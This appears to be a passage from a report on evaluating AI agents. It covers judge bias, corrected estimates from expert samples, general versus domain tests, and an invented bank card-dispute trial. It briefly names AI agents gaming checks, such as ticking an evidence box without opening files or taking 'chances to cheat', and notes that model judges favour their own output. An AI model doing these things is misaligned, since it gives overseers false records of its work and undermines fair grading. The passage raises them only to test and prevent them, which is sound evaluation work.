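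*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a good design for testing an AI grader and experts on equal terms. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria graded 159 responses without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The pass mark is less convincing because a smaller sample makes it easier to meet. The AI grader could pass if the confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average, and that interval widens as the sample shrinks.

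### Model judges and agent judges

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use model judges. An ordinary model judge grades only what it is given, while an agent judge can also check the work, for instance by querying a database. You et al. count a system as an agent judge only if the results of such checks feed into its verdict, so a simple vote among several copies of a model doesn't qualify.

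Agent judges have agreed closely with human graders on code. In a test on 55 AI development tasks, an agent judge differed from the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, against 31% for an ordinary model judge (described in Yu, 2025, *When AIs Judge AIs*). Software suits agent judges because they can open files and check each requirement, but the advantage may not carry over to other work. A comparison of five agent judges by You and colleagues found uneven gains on three common benchmarks, mostly of people's preferences.

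Most measurements of agreement in professional domains cover ordinary model judges. The table includes a result from *MeditronFO* (2026), a medical-model project that tested the open model Gemma-4-31B as a judge on HealthBench.

| Work graded | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, full set (*MeditronFO*) | 0.672 | 0.698 | Macro-F1 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases (*JHealthBench-L*) | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 | Macro-F1 |
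| AlphaEval reports (Lu and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.70 and 0.78 | Kappa |
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 70.8% | 65.7% | Agreement, half credit for ties |

On health questions and company reports, a model judge agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, which is a modest achievement where the experts often disagree. In GDPval, the judge's agreement with experts was five percentage points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. This gap is larger than it looks, because a grader could get 50% by always calling a tie. Counting only agreement above 50%, the judge achieved about three quarters of what the experts did.

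Judges are also biased in consistent directions. The AlphaEval judge agreed more with the lenient expert than with the strict one. OpenAI's GDPval judge agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's own strong models, and other research has found that models tend to favour their own output. On one part of HealthBench, the judge used for *MeditronFO* scored a model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's judge had, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

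Such biases make it risky to treat a judge's grades as if experts had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that compare systems using a biased judge. For ratings on a five-point scale, the studies were most likely to find a difference that didn't exist when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small, steady bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

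### Correcting many model grades with a few expert ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to use a biased judge safely. The judge grades every case and experts grade a random sample. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the experts and the judge in that sample to the judge's overall average:

corrected estimate = judge's mean over all cases + mean of (expert − judge) in the sample

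Suppose a judge finds errors in 4.0% of 5,000 cases. In 200 cases that experts also grade, the judge finds errors in 4.5% and the experts in 7.0%. The corrected error rate is

4.0% + (7.0% − 4.5%) = 6.5%

Its standard error is

SE = √(s²_d / n + s²_j / N)

where n is the number of cases that experts graded, N is the number that the judge graded, s²_d is the variance of the differences between expert and judge, and s²_j is the variance of the judge's grades. (The formula treats the two sets of cases as separate, but having the 200 among the 5,000 hardly changes the result.)

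The variance of the differences depends on how often the judge and the experts pick out the same cases, which the percentages don't reveal. In the sample, the judge flagged nine cases and the experts 14. If eight were the same, the two differed on seven cases, so

s²_d = 7/200 − 0.025² ≈ 0.0344

s²_j = 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384

SE = √(0.0344/200 + 0.0384/5,000) ≈ 0.0134

The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9% to 9.1%. The table compares this with using either source alone.

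| Method | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 5,000 cases | 4.0% | 3.5% to 4.5% |
| Experts alone, 200 cases | 7.0% | 3.5% to 10.5% |
| Judge corrected by experts | 6.5% | 3.9% to 9.1% |

The judge's grades alone give by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is probably centred on the wrong number. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 360 expert grades without a judge, so the experts had to grade roughly 160 fewer cases for the same precision.

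A poor judge can make matters worse. If the judge and the experts had only four flagged cases in common, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = experts' mean + λ × (judge's mean over all cases − judge's mean in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The software sets λ from the data. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with the experts' grades is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is about 0.49 when the judge and the experts flag eight of the same cases, and 0.10 when they flag four of the same cases. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 expert grades. Even 200 grades are not many when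 errors are rare, because one or two more disagreements would noticeably change the estimate.

The sample that experts grade has to be random. If they graded only the cases the judge had flagged, they would find its false alarms but none of the errors it had missed. The evaluator also needs a new sample for each new agent, as the Center for AI Safety's inflated scores for newer agents showed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers another correction that works even if the expert-graded cases differ somewhat from the rest, but only if an assumption about how the judge behaves holds.

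The method has worked outside simulations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapted it to systems that rank documents and checked it against an experiment in a live product.

Such a correction estimates the error rate the experts would have reported if they had graded every case, so it can't be more accurate than their judgement. If they notice only 80% of real errors and never raise a false alarm, a corrected rate of 6.5% means a true rate of about 8.1%. More grades from the same experts would narrow the interval but leave it centred on 6.5%. To find the missed errors, the evaluator would have to check what happened afterwards in a sample of the cases the experts passed.

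## Combining expert knowledge with general tests

An evaluation's result depends on what it compares and which outcome it measures, as well as on who the judges are. The table shows these three points for seven cases.

| Case | Autonomy | Compared with | Outcome | Who judged | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Consult, Kenya (2026 trial) | Advice only | Officers without the tool, chosen at random | Treatment failure within 14 days | Kenyan family physicians | Small benefits, rare harms |
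| AMIE, Boston | Advice, with a physician watching | Clinicians who had seen its transcript | Diagnoses, plans, safety stops | Internists | Emergencies, effect on health |
| Doctronic, Utah | Prepares renewals for approval | Nothing | Agreement with physicians | The company's own physicians | Errors the physicians also missed |
| Alpha Arena | Trades without approval | Five other models | Profit over 17 days | The market | Whether skill or luck made the profit |
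| Commonwealth Bank voice bot | Handles some calls alone | Earlier call numbers | Calls per week | The bank | Other changes in demand |
| Patches for open-source projects | Writes code for others to merge | Human-written patches | Whether a maintainer would merge it | Four maintainers | Corrections after feedback |
| Remote Labor Index | Delivers a finished project | A professional's version | Whether a client would accept it | Human evaluators | Unclear briefs, later use |

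Only the Kenyan trial randomly assigned some staff to work without the AI, and the tool it tested could only give advice. The trading models and the voice bot could act without needing approval, but neither evaluation could show what would have happened without them. Evidence should be stronger for agents with more authority, but in these cases it was mostly weaker.

None of the seven evaluations reported, as a main result, how often the agent would decide the same case differently on a second run. Testing this requires little knowledge of medicine or banking, but only a doctor can judge whether a changed decision would harm a patient. Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge an evaluation should be based on.

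### Domain-specific or general tests?

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that evaluations must fit the setting where a system will work and cannot be "one size fits all". They report that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where systems with impressive benchmark scores brought little practical benefit. It argues that evaluators should measure how a system changes what its users can do over time. For a tutoring agent, that might mean testing pupils a month later without the agent's help. The 28 cases show that the problem extends beyond medicine, but since all of them are failures, they can't be used to estimate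 how often high scores bring little benefit.

The main difficulty with this approach is that, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, case-by-case evaluation rarely scales. If hospitals each wrote their own tests, they would duplicate much of the work, and nobody could compare the results. Local experts also tend to test for failures they already know. A bank's fraud investigator knows the tricks of dishonest merchants, but may never have met a colleague who marks evidence as reviewed without opening the file because the software accepts it. Experts can also struggle to choose which outcome to measure. After their trial, the Kenyan researchers still called it an open question which main outcome suits a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care.

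The opposing view is that some properties hold across domains. Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns about reliability in several safety-critical industries. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by rating 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and understanding what other people believe. Each rating, from 0 to 5 or more, measures how much of that ability the question requires. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has a logical reasoning ability of 2 and a question requires 4, it will probably fail, and the gap in reasoning is a likely explanation.

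The researchers then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. The table gives the predictors' average discrimination (0.5 is chance).

| Source of the questions | General scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

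The general scales had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they held up better on unfamiliar ones. That is good evidence that some abilities carry over. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. If this is ordinary accuracy, the figure to compare it with is 71%, the share of questions GPT-4o got right, because a predictor that always forecast success would do that well. (It may instead be the discrimination score, which was also 0.88 for GPT-4o, though on familiar tasks.)

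However, all of these questions came from benchmarks with an answer key, not from work with patients, customers or failing databases. The predictor forecasts whether a model will match the key, and a domain expert still has to write that key. The predictions were also worse for reasoning models, which many agents now use. For OpenAI's o1, discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues see better benchmark evaluation as a prerequisite for real-world assessment, not a replacement for it.

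The two positions can be reconciled, because a method of measurement can apply in a new domain even when its results don't. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 was far more consistent on airline tasks than on GAIA. A bank can therefore use the same formula for consistency, but it has to measure its own agent on its own cases. It also has to decide what counts as an error and how serious it is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose treating evaluation as a measurement problem from the social sciences. They argue that one advantage is that people with different expertise can take part in the debate about what to measure. A fraud investigator, for example, can contribute without being able to program the test.

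US guidance also allows for both expert knowledge and general tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. A separate NIST draft covers good practice in running benchmarks and also starts with defining the objectives.

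### A procedure in eight steps

An organisation can combine the two kinds of knowledge as follows:

1. State the claim to be tested, including the exact version of the agent, the cases it will handle and the result that would refute the claim.
2. Ask domain experts to name the outcomes, the prohibited actions and the severity weights before anyone sees results.
3. Take the stresses from general research: repeated runs, reworded requests, tool faults, long tasks and chances to cheat.
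4. Run the agent silently on live cases.
5. Let it work under supervision, with written rules for stopping.
6. Leave a random share of cases to the usual process as a comparison arm.
7. Extend the agent's authority in stages.
8. Monitor it after release, and go back to step 3 whenever it changes.

The experts do their work early because people who have seen the results may be tempted to change the standard. If an agent has just made three serious mistakes, for example, its sponsors can easily convince themselves that the mistakes were not so serious.

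### An invented example: card disputes

Suppose a British bank handles 2,000 card disputes a week. In each, a customer reports a payment they didn't make or goods that never arrived, and a member of staff decides whether to give a refund. The bank wants an agent to make these decisions and claims that the agent's errors will cost less than those of staff.

The bank's fraud investigators and complaints staff define two kinds of error. A minor error, such as refunding a small payment that the customer did make, costs £20 on average. A severe error, such as dismissing a genuine fraud report and leaving the thief with a working card, costs £5,000. The experts also list actions the agent must never take, such as changing a customer's phone number or giving a merchant the customer's address. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing these limits with a separate check that the agent can't disable,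 because an instruction in the prompt might fail.

The expected cost of errors per case is

cost = (minor error rate × £20) + (severe error rate × £5,000)

The table applies this to two agents and to the bank's own staff.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Correct decisions | Cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% | £0.80 + £50.00 = £50.80 |
| Agent B | 7.9% | 0.1% | 92.0% | £1.58 + £5.00 = £6.58 |
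| Staff | 6.0% | 0.2% | 93.8% | £1.20 + £10.00 = £11.20 |

Agent A is the most accurate but by far the most expensive. Agent B is the best choice, even though it makes the most errors. The experts don't need to agree on exact costs to reach this conclusion. A's rate of minor errors is 3.9 percentage points lower than B's, and B's rate of severe errors is 0.9 points lower than A's, so B is better than A whenever a severe error costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a minor one (3.9/0.9).

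The Princeton team's default weights (1 for a severe breach, 0.25 for a minor one) are just below that threshold. If each error is a breach, A's average harm is 0.0200 and B's is 0.0208, so the weights slightly favour A. A bank that used these weights along with the formula would choose A, whose errors cost almost eight times as much as B's.

#### Stresses and silent testing

The bank then uses general research to look for failures that the experts wouldn't expect. It runs the agent five times on each of 200 past disputes, rewrites the customers' messages as hurried people might type them, and includes disputes with months of correspondence. It also adds a checkbox that the agent could tick without reading the evidence, then compares the ticks with the record of files the agent opened.

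Suppose the test of tool faults reveals a problem. In real use, the database of merchants' records fails to respond in 2% of cases, and B then dismisses a genuine fraud report one time in ten. This adds

0.02 × 0.10 × £5,000 = £10

to the cost of each case, which brings B to £16.58 and makes it worse than staff. The general test supplied the fault, and the experts' figures showed that it mattered. The bank can fix this by having B pass the case to a person when the database fails. Pan and colleagues would count such a handover as reliable behaviour, whereas a plain success rate might count it as a failure.

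After the repair, B decides live disputes in the background, but only the staff's decisions take effect. Reviewers grade both sets of decisions without knowing which came from B. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases, by the rule of three, the head of fraud would need about 3,000 reviewed cases with no severe errors.

B would probably fail that test, because an agent with a true severe-error rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a severe error. B would need a true rate of about one in 13,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. But the bank can use weaker evidence to choose between the agents. If B makes three severe errors in 3,000 cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 0.26%. At that rate, its errors would cost £14.50 a case, which is far less than A's £50.80 but more than the £11.20 for staff. Silent testing alone therefore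 can't establish that B is better than the people it would replace.

#### Supervision and the comparison arm

In the next step, B prepares decisions and staff approve each one. The bank writes its stop rules beforehand, as Brodeur and colleagues did in Boston. They trained the supervising physicians on the four stop criteria and had them record any interruption straight after each chat. The supervisor was never the clinician who later saw the patient.

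The bank stops its pilot immediately if the agent takes a prohibited action, or at the third severe error in the first 500 cases. An agent like A, with five severe errors expected in 500 cases, would reach the error limit about 88% of the time, compared with about 1% for B. The limit would therefore usually catch a dangerous agent quickly and seldom stop a good one by chance.

For the comparison arm, the bank randomly assigns customers to B or to staff. Costs vary enormously, because nearly every case costs little or nothing and a few cost £5,000. The variances are about 25,000 for B and 50,000 for staff, and the difference to be detected is £4.62. The number of cases needed in each group, calculated as for the voice bot, is

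(1.96 + 0.84)² × (25,000 + 50,000) / 4.62² ≈ 27,500

At 2,000 disputes a week, the trial would take more than six months.

Reviewers can't read 55,000 cases, but the bank's later losses will include any caused by a thief whose card still worked. Someone also has to check that the two groups stay separate. In the Kenya trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult, resulting in 45 recorded protocol violations.

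If B does better than staff, the bank can let it decide simple disputes without approval, then add harder ones. Each stage needs its own evidence, because a low error rate on disputed taxi fares is weak evidence of how B would handle claims against a bankrupt holiday company. The bank could also limit the damage from errors by automatically freezing the card whenever a customer reports fraud, whatever the agent decides. That might cut the cost of a severe error from £5,000 to £500, and B's errors would then cost £2.08 a case. The rule would also limit the damage from staff errors, and it requires no trial of the agent.

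### Monitoring after release

Operators of agents in routine use often rely on users to report problems, but at a university hospital in Brussels this feedback soon became less frequent. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe the hospital's assistant, which searches patients' records and medical literature, summarises documents and drafts notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then released the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. In just over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of the answers.

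Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and gave more feedback because they knew they were in a study. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on user reports, because a successful pilot can lead them to expect more reports than they will later receive.

The ratings were also hard to interpret. One physician in the pilot rated an answer positively but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Another reported that the assistant had made up a statement that palliative care was under consideration, then added that the statement was true but was not in the notes. The most common reason for a negative rating was that the assistant had left something out. But users can report an omission only if they already know the missing fact, so there were probably more omissions than they reported.

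Griot and colleagues suggest reading a systematic sample of conversations and using other AI models to look for unsafe answers. The sample could be small. If reviewers had read 15 randomly chosen conversations a week, they would have covered about 340 over the same period. If 5% of those contained a serious error, the hospital could estimate the true rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. The 190 volunteered ratings can't provide such an estimate, because nobody knows how the rated answers differ from the rest. Reviewers would need permission to read patients' data, though. For privacy reasons, the researchers classified conversations only by their title and first message, without looking at the answers.

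A small random sample will still miss rare harms, so operators also need a system for reporting incidents. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the US database of adverse events after vaccination, which helped reveal cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. This led to a warning and an adjusted dose for males aged 12 to 17. The harm was concentrated in one group, so an average over all patients could have hidden it.

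Incident counts need to be compared with how much an agent is used. If complaints about the bank's agent rise from eight to 12 a month while the number of disputes it handles doubles, the complaint rate has fallen. Pan and colleagues make the same point with data on self-driving test cars in California. Ranking four companies by the number of times their cars left autonomous mode gives a different order from ranking them by the rate per mile.

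### Is this too expensive?

Thorough evaluation takes time from people who have other work. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls evaluation the bottleneck in deploying agents, partly because it requires so much domain expertise. Even general tests can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

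If a reviewer at the invented bank needs 20 minutes per case and costs £40 an hour, reviewing 3,000 cases costs £40,000. Choosing A instead of B would cost the bank an extra £44.22 per dispute, or about £88,000 a week, so the review would pay for itself within four days if it prevented that mistake.

The objection is much stronger for a small lender with 50 disputes a week. The lender would need more than a year to collect 3,000 cases, and the wrong choice would cost it only about £2,200 a week. It could keep a person approving every decision, or join others that use the same agent and pool their results. Weidinger and colleagues favour shared tools and institutions for similar reasons, pointing to the US agencies that test drugs and cars. The lender would still have to check a few hundred of its own cases, since its customers may differ from the other lenders' customers.

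Automation can reduce the programming, but it does less to replace the experts. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* found that evaluations written by AI without specific guidance contained 12 or more scattered measures per agent. These evaluations favoured figures such as response time over whether the agent had done its task, so the measures that are easiest to automate may be the least important.

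Evaluation can also look expensive because it has a separate budget. The Brussels hospital paid $400,000 for the server that runs its assistant, though the server has other uses. Reading 340 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 57 hours.

### What if the model changes before the trial reports?

The Kenyan trial's results were published 11 months after the last patient enrolled, and by then the model it tested was old. The bank's trial would take over six months, and the vendor might replace the model twice in that time. If evidence applies only to the exact version tested, even a careful trial's results could be out of date when they are published.

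Part of the Kenyan result will still apply after the model is replaced, because treatment failure will still be uncommon in those clinics and the officers will still be busy. This helps mainly with designing the next trial, and it can't show whether a newer model is safe.

US device regulation offers one way to handle updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

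Such a plan suits changes that a company controls and can foresee, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. It is less suitable for a hospital or bank that rents a general model, because the vendor may change many behaviours at once without saying which. The plan also depends on the quality of its tests. A bank could still copy the idea by requiring in its contract notice of every update and access to the old version until the new one has passed its tests.

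The Brussels hospital, which runs its model on its own server, tests each update in two steps. It first runs the new version on MedQA and a set of internal tasks, then has selected physicians try it in real clinical work for a fixed period. Larger changes get longer trials, and the hospital releases or rejects the update based on the physicians' feedback. The physicians' trial is probably the more valuable step, because MedQA scores predicted users' results poorly in the UK study.

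The bank can re-test with less work by running the old and new versions on the same 2,000 recent disputes and having staff read only those where the decisions differ. If 3% differ, they read 60 cases. This works well for finding large changes. But if the update doubled severe errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, the sample would contain only two extra errors on average, with a 14% chance of none. The bank should therefore add invented disputes with a hidden danger, and repeat the tool faults and chances to cheat from step 3. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varies an agent's configuration while keeping the task fixed. The same approach would help the bank find out whether a new problem came from the model, the prompt or a tool.

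Re-testing can show that a new version is no worse in the ways the bank thought to test, but not that customers are better off than they would be with staff. To find that out, the bank could continue its trial across versions, still assigning new customers at random after each update. If the vendor changed the model every 13 weeks, each version would handle about 13,000 disputes, and staff would handle another 13,000. That is about half the number needed to judge one version, but three versions together would be enough.

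The combined result would apply to the practice of using whichever version most recently passed the re-test. This is closer to what the bank will do than a result for a single version, but an average can hide a bad update. If one version saved £8 a case compared with staff and the next cost £1 more than staff, the average saving would be £3.50, and the bank might keep the worse version. The bank should therefore also report each version separately and compare it with staff in the same weeks, because thieves change their methods too.

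The bank could then permanently leave a small random share of disputes to staff. It could compare every later version of the agent with their work, and it would still have people who know how to handle disputes if it had to withdraw an update.
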